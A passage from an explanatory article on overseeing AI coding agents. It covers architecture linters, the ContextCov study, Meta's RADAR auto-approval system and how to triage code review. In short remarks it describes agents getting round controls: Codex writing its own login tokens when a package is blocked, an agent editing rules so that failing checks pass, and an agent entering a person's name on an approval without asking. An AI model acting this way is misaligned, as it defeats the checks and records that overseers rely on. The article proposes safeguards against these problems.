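Lopopolo's team used such checks heavily because its engineers wrote no code by hand. In five months, the team, which grew from three engineers to seven, had Codex produce about a million lines of code. The program's layers have a fixed order, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Custom linters reject anything else, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the problem. Within those limits the agent has a lot of freedom. For example, the team requires it to check the format of incoming data but lets it choose the library.

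The checks didn't catch everything. At first, engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. They later turned more of their preferences into rules and had agents do the cleaning. Human review of pull requests is optional on this team. Lopopolo gives no defect rate and acknowledges that nobody knows how the architecture will hold up over several years. OpenAI sells Codex, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

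*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tested a way to automatically turn instruction files into checks. A model reads each rule and writes a small program that enforces it, for instance by blocking a forbidden command or tracing which parts of the code import which others. An agent running GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 tasks from public Python projects.

| What the agent had | Final changes that broke no rule | Tasks solved |
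|---|---|---|
| The instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| The file and comments from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| The file and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

With the checks, none of the remaining violations concerned architecture. The comparison favours the checks, however, because Sharma used the same ones to guide the agent and to measure its compliance. The projects' instruction files were also new, written by a model from existing documentation.

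False alarms are the main drawback. People examined 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code and found that about 83% were real. The system also applies unclear rules strictly, so a rule to use one package manager blocks all the others everywhere in the project, even if the rule's author had only one folder in mind. Some rules are hard to turn into an ordinary program. For example, a rule in the code editor VS Code forbids one component from using another's stored settings directly. Sharma has a model judge such cases, and the system only issues a warning.

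Most teams could start with three checks, on dependencies, component boundaries and access control.

| Stop the merge when a change ... | How a program can tell | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a dependency | It compares the package lists before and after | Code that the agent writes itself to avoid needing a package |
| Crosses a component boundary | It traces the imports | Connections that the program makes only while running |
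| Alters access control | It watches the files that contain the access rules | A new page that never calls those rules |

The gap in the dependency check could make security worse. If the check rejects a login package, an agent may write its own login tokens instead, as Codex sometimes did without any such rule. The error message should therefore include an instruction to stop and ask a person. An agent with permission to edit the rules can also make a failing check pass, so any change to the checks or their rules should need a person's approval.

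Teams also need a plan for old violations. A check that fails because of 107 existing imports would block every merge, so the team has to list those imports as exceptions and apply the rule to new code. Ghimire and Damian cite research in which such a check ran on every change and developers fixed the violations before each release. In another industrial study they cite, more than half of the violations remained four months after they were found.

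### Sort changes by the decisions in them

After the automatic checks, a team has to divide its reviewers' time among the remaining changes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests a fast lane for changes such as translated documentation and a slow lane for changes such as restructuring the database behind a login system.

Meta already does this on a large scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of agents, while the share that got a review within 24 hours fell. Meta's answer is a system called RADAR, which approves and merges some changes without a human reviewer. A change has to pass several stages:

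1. RADAR checks who or what wrote the change. For example, a recurring task for Meta's own coding agent qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people seldom rejected or reversed them.
2. It excludes sensitive code, such as code covered by financial reporting rules.
3. A statistical model scores how likely the change is to cause a failure in a live product. Tasks with a strong record may go ahead if the score is in the safer half of all changes, while most changes by people have to be in the safest 5%.
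4. A language model reads the code and rejects anything outside a list of safe types, such as added tests or the removal of unused code.
5. Automatic tests run before the merge.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR picks the safest changes and leaves the hard ones to people, so these lower rates don't show that it reviews better than they do. They do suggest that a company can identify many changes that rarely cause trouble.

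Incidents are a poor measure of design, though, because a bad design choice may not cause one for years. The risk score also misses many of the changes that do cause incidents. In an example from Adams and colleagues, reviewers who examined the riskiest 10% of changes would see only 60% of those that cause an incident.

A team that cares about design should therefore sort changes by the decisions they contain as well as by their risk. It can write a short list of decisions that always go to a person, such as a new dependency, an interface other teams will use, a new place to store data, or a change to who may see what. The automatic checks can recognise some of these. An AI reviewer can look for the rest, and the person who ran the agent can declare any they know of.

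Agarwal and colleagues expect rules like these to shorten the wait for review if people have to review only important changes, and to lengthen it if they have to review every change. They consider this one of the contested links in their theory.

Rotating reviewers might limit the kind of habituation that Anthropic found with permission prompts, because nobody would get a long run of similar pull requests. There is little direct evidence that rotation works for agents' code, and it would backfire if the next reviewer didn't know the rule about the data-access layer. A team can limit that risk by rotating only among people who know the component, and by pairing a newcomer with one of them when there are too few.

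### Record who decided

The Bashi AI case showed that the account on an approval may not reveal whether a person made the decision. If each agent has its own account, the record shows who acted, but for listed decisions the team also needs the name of the person who decided.

A few lines in the pull request or commit message would be enough. For the membership site, the entry could record that the owner decided on 3 December to keep pictures in a storage service rather than in a folder on the server, because a second server was planned, and that an agent's account submitted the code. An agent can draft most of this, but it could also enter a person's name without asking them. So the named person should confirm the entry from an account that no agent can use, and should be able to explain the choice if a colleague asks.

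### The profile picture again

The request to let users upload a profile picture left six decisions open. An engineer doesn't need to make all of them, only those that are hard to reverse or depend on something the agent can't find in the code.

| Decision | Who decides | How the team makes sure |
|---|---|---|
| Where the pictures go | The owner, who knows about the second server | The agent asks before it starts |
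| Which library resizes them | The agent, if the package is on the approved list | A new package stops the merge |
| What form the interface takes | The agent, unless other companies or an app will use it | The instruction file points to a neighbouring feature as the model |
| What happens if an upload fails | The owner, who wants members to keep their old picture | A test interrupts an upload |
| Which component owns the code | An engineer, because events will need pictures too | The plan names the component, and an import check protects it |
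| What size and type limits apply | The agent | Anyone can change the numbers later |

Three of the six decisions go to a person every time, and making them takes a few minutes. The test for a failed upload also protects that decision later, because it will fail if another agent, without the decision in its context, reverses it while cleaning up the code.

### An illustration: 40 changes a week

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a team merges 40 changes a week, and six of them contain a decision on its list. A reviewer spends 45 minutes on each of those and five minutes on each of the other 34:

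6 × 45 + 34 × 5 = 440 minutes, or about 7.3 hours

Reviewing all 40 changes for 30 minutes each would take 20 hours. Sorting them by importance cuts the review time to just over a third of that, and each of the six important changes gets 45 minutes instead of 30.

The saving depends on sorting changes correctly. If a harmless change ends up in the slow group, the team loses 40 minutes. If a change with an important decision ends up in the fast group, it gets five minutes of review instead of the 30 it would have had without sorting. In five minutes, a reviewer can see that the upload works but probably doesn't have time to ask where the pictures go. The approval looks the same as any other, and other code starts to depend on the decision before anyone learns that it was made.

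Suppose eight of the 40 changes really contained a listed decision, so the sorting missed two. Each week, the team could pick two of the 34 quick changes at random and give them the full 45 minutes, which would bring the week's review time to about 8.7 hours. Over half a year, the team would examine 52 changes this way. The sorting would also have misplaced 52 changes in that time, and the team would find about three of them. That is far too few to rely on as protection, but the team can learn from each one what kind of decision the sorting misses, then add it to the list or write an automatic check for it.
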